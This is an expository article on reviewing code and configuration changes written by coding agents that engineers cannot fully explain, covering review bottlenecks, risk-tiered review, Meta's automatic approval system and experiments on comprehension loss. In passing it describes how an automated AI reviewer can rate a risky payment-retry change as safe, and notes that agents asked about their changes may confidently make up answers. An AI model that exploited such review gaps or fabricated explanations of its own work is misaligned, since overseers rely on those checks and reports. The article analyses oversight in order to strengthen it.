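# Reviewing AI-Proposed Code and Configuration Changes That Engineers Cannot Fully Explain

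## What it means to understand a change before it goes live

In code review, someone other than the author examines a proposed change to software before it takes effect. The change may be to code or to configuration, the settings that govern how programs and servers behave. For most of the history of software, a person wrote each change, and colleagues could ask that person about it. Coding agents, which are AI systems that edit files and run commands on their own to complete a programming task, now write many of the changes that organisations put into production, the live system that customers use. A human still submits each change and answers for it, and a human reviewer usually still approves or refuses it. Some of these changes are opaque, meaning that neither the submitter nor the reviewer can explain, from what they have examined, why the change works or what else it does.

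Nobody understands the whole of a large software system, and review has never required it. The important questions are which facts about a change somebody must know before it goes live, and at what point that person can still stop it.

### From request to release

Suppose that the checkout page of an online shop hangs for half a minute whenever the company that processes its card payments responds slowly. An engineer asks a coding agent to fix the problem, and the agent replaces two settings:

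```
- payment_timeout_seconds = 30
- payment_retries = 0
+ payment_timeout_seconds = 5
+ payment_retries = 3
```

This display is a diff. A minus sign marks each line the agent removed, and a plus sign marks each line it added.

Whoever is responsible for the checkout page could have stopped the change before any code existed, by declining the request or asking for a different fix. Once the agent has produced the diff, the submitter can discard it, ask for another attempt, or open a pull request, where colleagues can read the diff with a description and discuss it. A server then runs the team's automated tests, which are small programs that run parts of the software on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. Many teams configure their tools so that a failing test blocks the change, though an administrator can usually override the block.

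Next, a reviewer reads the diff and the description, then approves the change, asks for alterations or rejects it. Merging adds the approved change to the team's shared code. Anyone with permission to merge, often the submitter, can hold the change back at this point. Release puts the merged change onto the live servers. The engineer in charge can postpone the release or try the change on a small share of traffic first. The engineer can also order a rollback, which returns the live system to its earlier state but does not refund a customer whose card the shop has already charged twice.

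Normally, only the submitter and the reviewer read the changed lines. The test server runs them regardless of their purpose, and the people who merge and release the change rely largely on the reviewer's approval. If nobody understood the change at submission or review, the later stages will not usually make up for it.

### Four things a person may know about a change

The two new lines are easy to read. They make the shop wait five seconds for an answer instead of thirty, and retry up to three times after a failure. A reviewer who knows this may know nothing about the change beyond its text.

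Understanding a change also means knowing how it behaves when it runs. Suppose that on a busy evening the payment company needs eight seconds for each request. Under the old settings, the shop waited eight seconds and the payment went through. Under the new ones, it gives up after five seconds and sends the request again, and after four attempts and twenty seconds the customer sees an error. The payment company may still have carried out all four requests and, unless it recognises the repeats as one order, charged the customer four times. The shop has also sent up to four times the usual number of requests to a company that was already struggling.

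Understanding a change also means knowing why the agent chose this solution over another. It may have chosen four attempts of five seconds each because the web server in front of the shop times out any page after 25 seconds, or it may have reproduced values that are common in other projects. The diff would be identical in both cases. An engineer who later wants to raise the timeout to ten seconds needs to know the reason, because if the 25-second limit exists, four ten-second attempts would exceed it and break the page.

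Other parts of the system may also depend on the two settings. If the program that issues refunds reads the same file, refunds can now go out more than once. The payment company may cap requests per minute. The diff doesn't include these details because they didn't change.

Reviewers learn what a change says by reading it. They learn how it behaves by running it under realistic conditions, although a test in which a simulated payment company answers instantly would pass under both the old and the new settings. They find the dependencies by searching the code and asking the owners of other programs. They can learn the reason for the change only from whoever chose the solution, or from a record made by them at the time. A reviewer can think of a plausible reason afterwards but cannot check that it was the actual one.

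### Naur's theory of what a program is

*Programming as Theory Building* (Naur, 1985) is the classic account of why understanding a program takes more than its text. The computer scientist Peter Naur argued that programming mainly produces a theory in the programmers' minds, and that the text and documentation are secondary. He took the word "theory" from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, for whom a person has a theory of an activity if they can do it well and also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. A programmer who has the theory of a program can relate each part to what it handles in the world, justify why each part is as it is, and see how a new demand would best fit in.

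His main evidence was a compiler, a program that translates a programming language into machine instructions. One group of programmers, A, had written it, and a second group, B, wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language. Group B was highly motivated and had the annotated program text, many written design discussions and the right to consult group A. Yet in several major cases it proposed additions that would have destroyed the design's simplicity and made no use of facilities already in the compiler's structure, which the documentation discussed at length. Members of group A spotted the problem instantly and suggested simple solutions within the existing structure. Other programmers then took over the compiler without group A's advice. About ten years later, a member of group A learned that the original structure was still visible, but that a mass of additions had made it useless.

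The case is relevant to opaque changes because nothing in it suggests that group B's patches would have failed a test. Naur observed that a programmer can usually make a modification in many ways that all produce correct behaviour, but that only some of them agree with the theory of the program. If the shop already had a queue for delayed payments, a programmer who knew the system would have sent slow payments there, and the agent's two lines would be the kind of patch group B proposed.

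Naur concluded that a program dies when the team that holds its theory dissolves, even if the program keeps running and producing useful results. The death becomes visible when someone asks for a modification and nobody can respond intelligently. He thought it strictly impossible to re-establish the theory from documentation alone, and recommended that a new team discard the old text and solve the problem afresh. His evidence is weaker than these claims. It consists of the compiler case and an industrial monitoring system of about 200,000 lines, whose fault-finders worked almost entirely from the annotated program text and their own long acquaintance with the system. The claim of impossibility rests on a philosophical argument that no set of written rules could capture how people recognise that a new situation resembles an old one, because people can't state the criteria they use. The compiler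 case supports a weaker but still serious conclusion, that capable people with good documentation can miss things the original developers could explain in conversation.

### Understanding as the main work of review

If Naur was right, reviewers should find it hard to judge changes to code they did not write, even with the diff and a description. Bacchelli and Bird (2013), in *Expectations, outcomes, and challenges of modern code review*, found this at Microsoft. They watched and interviewed 17 developers and testers as they reviewed, sorted 570 review comments by subject, and surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers. The programmers' main reason for reviewing code was to find defects, which 44% ranked first. But only 78 of the comments (14%) were about defects. Most of those were about small logic errors, such as a wrong condition, and five were about security. Comments on readability, unused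 code and better coding practice were about twice as common as comments on defects.

Bacchelli and Bird attributed the low count of defect comments to reviewers not understanding changes well enough to find defects. The changes might also have contained few defects, but Bacchelli and Bird set aside explanations of this kind because reviewers in the interviews complained about colleagues who corrected formatting and missed real mistakes. Understanding the change was the difficulty that came up most clearly in the interviews, and one senior developer said the hardest part was understanding the reason for the change. The second largest group of comments was questions and answers about what a change was for. In the survey, 91% said that unfamiliar files take longer to review, and 82% said that reviewers who know the files give different feedback, which they mostly described as deeper. When the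 description was not enough, reviewers went to talk to the author in person, in 20% to 40% of cases.

Those conversations were also meant to spread knowledge. All but one of the people interviewed said they reviewed partly to learn or to teach, and managers hoped that review would leave more than one person who knew each part of the code. The evidence for this benefit is weaker. Only 12 of the 570 comments pointed an author to something to learn from, and Bacchelli and Bird acknowledged that they had only people's word that knowledge spread. The data also come from one company in 2012, when people wrote the changes. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) draws on 76 blog posts, company articles and similar sources on AI-assisted programming. Some practitioners in those sources reported that review had changed from a conversation between developers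 into checking generated code. The collection cannot establish how common that is, and the researchers did not try to count.

### Cognitive, technical and intent debt

Programmers have long used "technical debt" to mean the extra work that hastily written code creates later. Margaret-Anne Storey, a software engineering researcher at the University of Victoria, has extended the metaphor to the knowledge around the code. Her 2026 paper, *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt*, distinguishes three kinds of debt by where each is found.

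| Debt | Where it lies | What it makes difficult | An instance in the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | In the code | Altering the system | Three programs each contain their own copy of the retry code |
| Cognitive | In people | Predicting what a change will do | Nobody on the team knows that a repeated request can charge a card twice |
| Intent | In documents, tests and other records | Knowing what the system is meant to do | No record gives the reason for the five-second limit |

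The debts make one another worse. Missing records keep newcomers from understanding the system accurately, people who understand it poorly write worse code, and bad code is harder to understand. But Storey expects AI tools to reduce technical debt, by tidying code and writing tests, while cognitive and intent debt grow, because programmers who accept generated code may not gain the partial understanding they would get from writing even messy code themselves. Controlled experiments have begun to measure that loss in individuals. Storey's own example is a student team that stalled in week eight of a course when simple changes kept breaking things elsewhere. The students blamed messy code, but when she questioned them, none could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to fit together. This is a teacher's diagnosis of a single team, with no comparison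 group that wrote its code by hand.

Intent debt can build up before anyone has forgotten anything. In *Cognitive Tours*, Storey (2026) describes making more than 20 commits (saved sets of changes) to her own tool in one evening of AI-assisted work, including a separate site and database for each student team in a course. She recorded none of it in the project's map of decisions. The top finding of an AI-assisted comparison of the commits with the map the next day was that the new arrangement contradicted a design record still marked as accepted. She could still explain the decision when she wrote it up some days later, so the problem was in the records. A collaborator who joined in the meantime would have read a design record that contradicted the code.

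Writers disagree on what to measure understanding against. In *Comprehension Debt*, the engineer Addy Osmani (2026) defines the title term as the gap between how much code exists and how much of it any human genuinely understands. Tavantzis and colleagues instead define cognitive debt as the gap between the understanding people have and the understanding their work requires. The second measure is more useful, because the first counts every unread library as debt even if nobody will ever need to open it.

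Sources also disagree about whether people know they are running up the debt. Osmani thinks it mostly grows without anyone deciding to let it. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (Lyu, Williams and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 20 people at 12 organisations that build coding agents and similar tools, and uses the same term for understanding that a team knowingly postpones. One interviewee described AI-generated code as containing a landmine that they had no choice but to walk past. Both plainly happen, but a reviewer can more easily do something about the debt a team knows it is taking on.

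### Compilers, libraries and colleagues

Engineers have always relied on code they never read. They trust compilers, build on libraries (collections of ready-made functions that other people publish), and call functions that colleagues wrote. Storey agrees that software development has never needed any one person to understand an entire system. She thinks the new problem is how fast the gap in understanding can grow and how hard it is to notice. Some engineers in her field go further and hold that much of this understanding is unnecessary, since managers have always had to trust their teams. A participant in the study by Lyu and colleagues recalled that programmers at first distrusted compilers and checked the machine code, but that most later stopped writing machine code altogether. The participant predicted the same course for AI.

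That participant also proposed keeping the specifications, tests and infrastructure and regenerating the code whenever it needs to change, so that nobody has to understand a particular version. Naur also recommended rewriting, but he wanted a new team to build a theory of the program by doing it, and the team doesn't build one when an agent regenerates the code. Lyu and colleagues surveyed 80 builders of such agents, and 67.1% rated regeneration effective. Fewer, 53.9%, said the same of handing poorly understood code back to an AI system to maintain, the lowest figure for any practice in the survey.

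Whether the comparison with compilers holds depends on why the older reliance was reasonable. A compiler has a stable interface, meaning a published and rarely changing account of its inputs and required outputs. The programming language's definition fixes what each line means, so a programmer can predict the result without seeing the machine instructions. Compilers and popular libraries are also widely used. Thousands of projects run the same version, so somebody has probably already found and reported a given fault. A colleague's function may have neither advantage, since it might have only three callers and change next week. It was reasonable to rely on that function because the colleague had built up a theory of it while writing it and could be asked about it, as group B asked group A.

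An AI-written change has no record of wide use, because the shop is the first organisation to run these settings in this system. Many people use the agent that wrote them, but that gives the agent only a general track record. A compiler's record carries over to each new program because the compiler applies the same rules every time, but an agent's behaviour can vary. One participant in the study by Lyu and colleagues could get different scores from two runs of the same version of an agent with the same model. Others found that an agent's behaviour changed after the provider updated the model, even though their own team had changed nothing.

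An agent's change is partly covered by an interface. If the agent rewrites the inside of a function and good tests specify how that function must behave, the programs that call it keep most of the protection they had. But the request to the agent was in ordinary language and specified very little. "Fix the hanging page" did not specify what should happen to a payment that takes eight seconds. Even a detailed written specification leaves edge cases, error handling and performance open, as Osmani points out, and two engineers who implement the same one will produce systems that differ in ways users may notice.

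A reviewer can question the agent that wrote the change, but practitioners in the collection by Tavantzis and colleagues warn that it may confidently make up an answer, and that whatever reasoning it had in its working context is gone when the session ends. A saved transcript helps, though Storey notes that developers who have such histories still struggle to keep their understanding of a system. These problems are not unique to AI. A programmer who pasted an answer from a public forum ten years ago also submitted code whose author was not available to question, and reviewers were also wrong to assume that the submitter understood it.

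Before opening the pull request, the submitter can stand in for the author by working out what the change does, its dependencies and a defensible reason for making it. A submitter who has only read the two lines can't tell the reviewer anything beyond what is already in the diff.

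## Deciding how closely each change is examined

A submitter's explanation is only useful if a reviewer has time to check it. Reviewers now have less time for each change, because AI systems have made changes much faster to write while people still review them at roughly the old speed.

Large firms' own figures give some idea of how much code AI writes. Google's chief executive said in April 2026 that AI generates 75% of the company's new code, up from 25% in 2024 and 50% in autumn 2025, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026). Jacobs adds in *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code* that engineers then review that code. Meta expected 65% of the engineers in some teams to write more than three quarters of their code with AI in the first half of 2026. A month after Google's announcement, Anthropic's finance chief said his company's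 share was "90%-plus". Thubron, in *Anthropic says more than 90% of its code is now written by AI*, listed that figure alongside more than 65% at Snap and 20% to 30% in some Microsoft projects, and warned that the numbers are hard to compare. Some count new code, while others count shipped code or any work done with AI help. All are self-reported, and several of these companies sell AI coding tools. The shares also don't measure how many changes each reviewer receives.

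### More changes for each reviewer

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) counts the changes at a mid-sized company that sells software to other businesses and puts no limit on its engineers' spending on AI tools. It uses company records covering 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. By April 2026, the company was labelling about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored.

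He and colleagues used a method called difference-in-differences to estimate how much AI had raised output. Suppose a developer opened 20 pull requests a month before using AI and 28 afterwards, while colleagues whose AI use did not change went from 20 to 22 over the same months. The developer's increase is eight and the colleagues' is two, so the estimated effect of AI is six extra pull requests a month. (The actual model compares proportional changes.) Because developers started using AI in different months, the researchers aligned each person's record to the month they started. The estimate relies on the assumption that, without AI, the developer would have followed the same trend as the colleagues. Output was flat before people adopted AI, which supports the assumption but can't prove it.

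The paper's preferred estimate is that, at April 2026 levels of AI use, developers opened 1.46 times as many pull requests as they would have without AI. The size of the effect is uncertain, partly because developers who were already productive may use AI more. Estimates of the average effect of adoption range from about 14% to 42%, depending on the estimator, and the two lowest were not statistically significant at the usual threshold.

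Total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, including growth that the method does not attribute to AI. The number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so the number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. The company's review practice changed as follows.

| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
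| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Only silent approval from people | about 50% | about 50% |

These are counts over time with no comparison group, so they cannot separate the effect of AI from that of other changes at the company. The median reviewer still commented in about three reviews a month but approved roughly twice as many changes without comment. Silent approvals at this company rose along with the number of changes reviewers received, though the counts do not explain why individual reviewers approved without commenting.

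Some of the results suggest otherwise. He and colleagues compared AI-authored pull requests with others by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. After the target was set, the AI-authored ones were no less likely to get a human review. They received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first review to merge. Reviewers were evidently no more willing to approve AI-written changes without careful review, but they had less time to review changes of any kind.

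If ten reviewers each spend two hours a week on review, they have 1,200 minutes in total, or 30 minutes for each of 40 weekly changes. At the company's growth rates, 15 reviewers would have 1,800 minutes for 124 changes, or about 14.5 minutes each. The company's median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so the time available to review a change of median size would fall from about 51 seconds per line to about 14. To restore the 30 minutes per change, each reviewer would have to spend slightly more than four hours a week on review. *What are code reviews even for?* (Houck, 2026) cites earlier research in which developers ideally wanted to spend about 7% of their time on review, or 2.8 hours of a 40-hour week.

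Other companies show the same pressure. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) applied a difference-in-differences design to records from 718 firms. After firms adopted AI agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. Coding became more productive, but the gain did not fully carry through to software output, which Chen and Stratton attribute to the review bottleneck. At the company in the study by He and colleagues, the slowest tenth of merged pull requests with a substantive human review took at least about 63 hours from first commit to merge before the surge, at least 114 hours at the worst point, and at least 73 hours in 2026. The company's overall times recovered because fewer pull requests went through such a review.

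### What a flat revert rate can show

If thinner review had let through a wave of obviously broken changes, reverts, which remove earlier changes, should have become more common. At He and colleagues' company, the share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly, and it did not rise for developers who adopted AI. The researchers also checked whether people who merged an AI-authored pull request were more likely than usual to open a bug fix in the same repository within a week. They were busier in general afterwards, but the excess of fixes over new features was only 0.3 percentage points, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

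This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but much weaker evidence that no faults got through. A faulty change is reverted only if somebody notices the fault, traces it to the change and decides to remove the change instead of patching around it. The online shop's new retry setting might do no harm until a busy evening months later, and the engineer on duty might then raise the timeout, which would not count as a revert. The share of changes reverted can also fall while the number of reverts rises. At April 2026 levels of AI use, reverts per developer were about 1.4 times their former level, while all pull requests were about 1.8 times theirs. He and his colleagues warn that counting reverts misses defects, incidents and poor maintainability.

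Reverts may also have stayed flat because the lost reviews had never caught many serious faults. In Bacchelli and Bird's Microsoft study, few review comments were about defects. If that explanation is right, the company mostly lost the other benefits of review, such as having a second person who knew why the code looked as it did. A revert count would not show that loss, because a change that works does not need reverting, even if nobody understands it.

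### Sorting changes by the harm they can do

Reviewing every change equally is the simplest policy. Nobody has to judge in advance which changes are dangerous, and a submitter can't avoid scrutiny by choosing a convenient label. This may work well enough when reviewers have 30 minutes for each change. With only 14.5 minutes, they spend too long on a corrected spelling mistake and far too little on a change to how the shop takes payments. They will probably then ration their attention anyway, each following a private rule that nobody has examined.

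A team can make explicit how it rations review effort by writing down a set of tiers. The properties that matter most are how much a bad change could break, whether a rollback would undo the harm, and whether the change touches something sensitive. The length of the diff is a poor substitute for any of them. The table below shows one way a team like the shop's could set the tiers.

| Tier | Blast radius | After a rollback | Sensitivity | Examination before release |
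|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic | An internal tool or a minor page | Nothing remains to repair | No money, personal data, permissions or security | Tests and automated review; people read a random sample each week |
| Standard | One feature that customers use | Staff can repair what remains within a day | None of the above | One reviewer who knows the code |
| Close | Several programs or most customers | Lasting harm, such as charges, lost data or sent messages | Any of the above, or records the law regulates | Two reviewers, one from the team that owns the affected system; a written account of effects and a rollback plan |

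A change goes in the highest tier it gets in any column. If nobody can fill in a column, the change goes in the close tier. The two-line retry change goes in the close tier because it touches payments and a rollback would not refund a customer. A 600-line change that renames variables in an internal sales chart can go in the automatic tier.

In the earlier example, the 15 reviewers have 30 hours for 124 changes. Suppose ten are in the close tier, 40 in the standard tier and 74 in the automatic tier. Two reviewers can spend 45 minutes each on every close-tier change, which takes 15 hours. Spending 20 minutes on each standard change takes another 13 hours and 20 minutes. The remaining 100 minutes are enough to review ten randomly chosen automatic changes for ten minutes each. The total is still 30 hours, but a payment change gets 90 minutes instead of the 14.5 it would get if every change were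 reviewed equally.

Assigning a tier requires some of the understanding that review is supposed to provide. If neither the submitter nor the reviewer knows that the refund program reads the same settings file, they may underestimate the blast radius. Teams can reduce this problem by basing tiers on facts that need no judgement about the diff. For example, a rule can put every change to the payment settings file in the close tier. But the rule has to list the right files, and somebody has to update the list when a once-harmless file becomes important. Submitters can also split a risky change, deliberately or not, into pieces that each look harmless. A coding agent that works in small steps may do this by default. When several changes serve one purpose, reviewers should therefore assign a tier to the whole task.

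### Automatic approval of low-risk changes

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed published account of automatic approval at scale. It reports that over a year, significant lines of code per human-submitted change rose by 105.9% and changes per developer per month rose by 51%. The paper attributes more than 80% of the growth to AI agents. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting for review.

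Meta responded with RADAR, a system that approves some changes without a human reviewer. It first sorts changes by who or what wrote them. If a fixed program makes the same mechanical edit in many places, engineers can approve the program once, and its individual changes skip AI review. If an AI model writes each edit, RADAR examines every change separately. One Meta agent works from stored prompts called runbooks. A runbook qualifies only if it caused no production incidents and had few reverts and few human rejections over the previous 60 days. RADAR also limits how many changes a runbook can merge per day.

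The AI-written changes then go through three checks, and a failure at any of them sends the change to a person. First, fixed rules exclude certain areas, such as open-source code and code subject to US financial-reporting law. Second, a machine-learning model ranks the change by how likely it is to cause harm, mainly a production incident. Changes from a runbook with a strong record must rank among the safest 50% to pass, and those from most other AI sources among the safest 20%. The default for changes that people submit is the safest 5%. Finally, a language model reads the diff and must place everything in it in a safe category, with a confidence of at least eight out of ten. An AI-written change that passes still waits for a set period, during which a person can reject it.

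When Adams and colleagues wrote, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them. The reviewed changes had a third of the revert rate of other changes and a fiftieth of the incident rate. These figures show that a large company can run automatic approval at this volume without an obvious disaster, but not that RADAR reviews better than people do. RADAR selects changes that are unlikely to fail, so they should fail less often however anyone reviews them. A fair test would randomly send half of the changes that qualify for automatic approval to human reviewers. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that the lack of random assignment limits what they can conclude.

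They also report that safety held steady after Meta relaxed the limit on the risk ranking from the safest 25% to the safest 50%, but other parts of the system may have changed at the same time. Adams and colleagues report a reduction of "over 330%" in the median time to close a change, which is literally impossible. Houck reads it as 3.3 times faster, or a cut of about 70%.

Any such system will rate some dangerous changes as safe. Adams and colleagues describe a setting at which the risk model flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 changes would cause an incident. The model flags 100 changes, including six of the ten, and rates the other 900 as low-risk, including the remaining four. An unflagged change therefore has about a 1 in 225 chance of causing an incident, compared with 1 in 100 for all changes. RADAR's limits are stricter, so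 a person would still review some of the four.

The shop's two-line diff shows how a small change can end up among them. Meta's AI reviewer treats high review effort and substantial restructuring as signs of risk, and the diff has neither. The reviewer's safe categories include defensive programming (code that guards against failures), and RADAR's safe patterns include improved error handling. Adding retries after a failed payment looks like both. The model might still flag the risk of a double charge, and Meta blocks certain configuration files from automatic approval when people submit the change. But a team that relies on the score alone has no protection if the model misses the risk. Rules based on which file is changed catch this case however harmless the diff looks.

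Automatic approval can also repeat a mistake quickly. Meta allows some high-volume runbooks up to 2,000 changes a day, so a flaw in one prompt could spread widely before monitoring detects it. A daily limit should depend on how many bad changes the team could find and undo. Local exceptions weaken the scheme further, because each organisation within Meta can set its own risk limits. One has loosened its limit for AI-written changes so far that it effectively bypasses the risk ranking and relies on the AI reviewer.

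The team learns nothing from approving a change automatically, even if the change is correct. Adams and colleagues think this loss is currently worth accepting because the changes RADAR handles differ from those people usually review, but they expect that this may change as automation spreads. The weekly sample in the automatic tier can preserve a little of the learning if reviewers read it to learn as well as to find faults.

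### Senior sign-off

Some organisations keep human approval and restrict who can give it. The best-known recent case is Amazon, although the company disputes much of the story. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that Amazon's retail website had four severe incidents in one week in March 2026, including one that kept shoppers from checkout, account details and prices for six hours. An internal briefing obtained by the Financial Times described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius" and linked it to AI-assisted changes. Roytburg adds that somebody deleted the reference to AI before the meeting. *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, a Decoder article that drew on the Financial Times, reported that junior and mid-level engineers would from then on need a senior engineer's approval for all AI-assisted code changes.

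Amazon responded that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and that only one involved AI tools. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also called reports of new approval requirements false and told Fortune (2026) that junior and mid-level engineers did not need senior sign-off for AI-assisted changes. The newspaper relied on internal documents it had viewed, and Amazon relied on its own investigation, so outsiders cannot determine whether the rule existed or how many incidents AI contributed to.

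If Amazon's account is entirely correct, a rule that covered only AI-written code would have missed the one incident in which AI played a part, because an engineer had acted on an AI tool's advice. A rule for AI-assisted changes might have covered it, but only if the engineer had counted reading the tool's answer as assistance and had declared it. Amazon attributed the damage to systems that let one team's error spread further than it should have.

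Other measures in the press reports depend on the system affected. Roytburg, citing CNBC, reports that a senior vice-president promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shopping site. NDTV, citing Business Insider, describes a 90-day reset for 335 systems that directly affect customers, during which engineers must get two reviews and document their changes before release. The reset is close to a review tier based on blast radius. Amazon also began requiring peer review for access to production after a separate incident in its cloud division.

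A sign-off rule based on AI use needs a reliable record of that use. He et al. had two records, the AI tools' usage logs and a label on each pull request, which disagreed. Of 113 developers with no AI use in the logs, 36 had submitted at least one pull request labelled as AI-authored. Once AI writes most changes, the rule also no longer helps decide which ones to examine closely. Suppose AI wrote 90% of the shop's 124 weekly changes, and junior and mid-level engineers submitted two thirds of those. About 74 changes a week would then go to senior engineers for sign-off. If five of the 15 reviewers are senior, they have a combined ten hours a week for review, or about eight minutes per change.

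Senior engineers also get less of their own work done when they have more to review. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (Xu, Medappa and colleagues, 2025) studied open-source projects owned by Microsoft after the release of GitHub Copilot, an early AI coding assistant. It compared projects in programming languages that Copilot officially supported with projects in other languages. The most experienced contributors reviewed 6.5% more code and produced 19% less of their own. Copilot then mostly suggested code as people typed, and volunteers don't have the same obligations as employees, so the figures may not apply to a company using agents. At Amazon, an employee quoted in PC Gamer's *Amazon owns up to needing more human oversight over AI code* called the daily workload "untenable" after more than 30,000 layoffs.

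Seniority also does not guarantee knowledge of the code in question. A senior engineer who has never worked on payments may be less likely to foresee a double charge than a mid-level colleague who maintains the refund program. Senior engineers' time is better spent reviewing close-tier changes, with one senior engineer and one person from the team that owns the system as the two reviewers for each. For the shop's ten such changes, at 45 minutes each, that takes seven and a half of the senior engineers' ten hours.

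## Checking that the person submitting the change can explain it

Reviewers of a close-tier change will spend part of their 45 minutes on questions that the submitter should be able to answer. Developers who work with coding agents generally accept this responsibility. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) compares statements by four practitioners, all of whom hold that a person remains responsible for the result. One of them, Ronacher, judges every line by the standard of hand-written code. But the paper also quotes a developer who no longer reads most of the code, so a submitter can accept responsibility for a change and still be unable to explain it to a reviewer.

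People also feel that AI-written code is less their own. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), students who had worked with ChatGPT considered an average of 45% of the code they submitted to be theirs, compared with 81% for students who had worked without AI. Feeling ownership of code doesn't show that someone understands it, but several groups of researchers have tested understanding directly by questioning people about code they had just finished.

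### What people know about code an AI wrote for them

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computer science students to build a web page for a variant of tic-tac-toe on a five-by-five board. They randomly assigned each student one of two assistants, both running on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025. One was an agent that edited the student's files, showed each edit as a diff and summarised what it had done. The other was a chatbot that could not see the files and gave only generic snippets of up to five lines, so its users had to write or adapt the code themselves. Afterwards the students answered 12 unannounced questions about their own code, seeing only short excerpts of it.

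The agent users finished the page faster and more accurately, but they scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on the questions. If scores follow a bell curve, a gap that size puts the average agent user below almost four fifths of the chatbot users. The gap varied a lot by question type.

| Question about the student's own code | Agent users | Chatbot users |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these names occur in it? | 70% | 79% |
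| Which of these two equivalent snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this snippet for? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen if this snippet changed? | 74% | 75% |

The largest gap, in recognising the code, matters least for review. People naturally recognise code they typed, and a submitter who has the diff open doesn't need to recognise it from memory. The gap on questions about the code's purpose matters more, because a reviewer will ask about that. The agent users also had more to remember, since their game logic averaged 125 lines, compared with 83 for the chatbot users. An AI model wrote the questions, and the researchers checked samples of them and found no difference in quality between the groups.

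With the agent, students who had done badly on an earlier web programming test submitted code as accurate as that of stronger students, but understood it less well. A reviewer therefore can't infer from a good diff that the submitter understands it.

Martin-Lopez, Tufano and colleagues found a smaller loss in *More Code, Less Understanding?*, which studied a more varied group of 69 people, including 14 professional developers and eight researchers. Each participant had up to 75 minutes for each of two programming tasks, one with any AI tool they liked and one without AI. OpenAI's o1 model then wrote technical questions about the code each person had produced. The median participant answered 87.5% correctly after working with AI and 100% after working without it. They also completed more than twice as much of the task with AI.

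Research-Driven Engineering Leadership's *How does AI-assisted coding impact code comprehension?*, a newsletter summary of the experiment, gives an odds ratio of 0.58 for answering correctly after working with AI. At that ratio, someone who would have answered 90% of questions correctly after working alone would answer about 84% correctly after using AI. The effect was statistically significant for open questions, such as why the participant had implemented something in a particular way, but not for closed questions about where the code did something. On the task where AI helped most, writing a set of tests from scratch, the median share of correct answers fell from 100% to 67%. Professionals and researchers as a group also did worse with AI, but there were too few of them for the loss to reach significance.

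A person may fail to answer questions about code and still work on it competently. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, tested how well people find errors in code, a task closer to maintenance. Their 35 participants were students, academic staff and professional developers. Each wrote one short Java function by hand, produced another with a chat assistant based on the model Qwen3-32B, and read only the description of a third. The researchers then planted errors, such as a reversed condition, in all three functions for the participants to find.

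| Code | Errors found | Average time on the task | Estimated seconds per error found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s | 32.5 |
| Produced with the assistant | 80.0% | 2 min 33 s | 41.6 |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s | 87.2 |

Participants were thus 20% faster with their own code and found 11% more of the errors. Oertel and colleagues tested only the combined measure in the last column, not those two differences separately, and adjusted it for the task, the order and the participants' experience. On that measure, the difference between hand-written and AI-assisted code was only narrowly significant (p = 0.043, with a usual threshold of 0.05). The advantage of AI-assisted code over unseen code was much clearer (p < 0.001). People evidently learned a good deal about these small functions by prompting and checking.

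Memory explains part of the result. Participants said they had remembered the original code for 59% of the errors they found in hand-written functions and 34% of those in AI-assisted ones. They were tested within the same session, so this advantage in memory might fade within weeks.

Anthropic researchers Shen and Tamkin randomly assigned 52 mostly junior engineers to learn Trio, a Python library unfamiliar to them, with or without AI. On a quiz about concepts they had used minutes earlier, the AI group scored 17% lower, which Anthropic equates to nearly two letter grades. The AI group was slightly faster, but the difference was not statistically significant, according to InfoQ (2026). This loss of general skill also affects later work, because an engineer who never learned how a library handles failures will struggle to explain any change that depends on it.

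### Experiments that found little or no loss

*Comprehension-Performance Gap in GenAI-Assisted Brownfield Programming* (Qiao and Haque, 2025) reports an experiment in which graduate students added features to an existing 3,818-line web application, with and without GitHub Copilot. The first version of the paper covers 18 participants, including three from a pilot study, and the revised version, used here, covers 15. Participants passed an average of 7.2 tests with Copilot and 4.2 without it. They scored 48% on questions about the application after using Copilot and 52% without it, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.59).

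An experiment with 15 people can easily miss a moderate loss of understanding. Everyone also worked without Copilot first, so they already knew the application when they began the Copilot task, which may have hidden a loss. Participants who passed more tests did not understand more. One passed nine tests with Copilot but scored zero on the questions about what would happen without a given piece of code.

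Oertel and colleagues describe an experiment with only 21 participants in which Alakmeh and colleagues found no major difference in comprehension between people working with and without AI. Some participants let the AI steer their work and did well only while they had it. They struggled to understand code and to apply what they had done to a new task. An average over the whole group can hide these difficulties.

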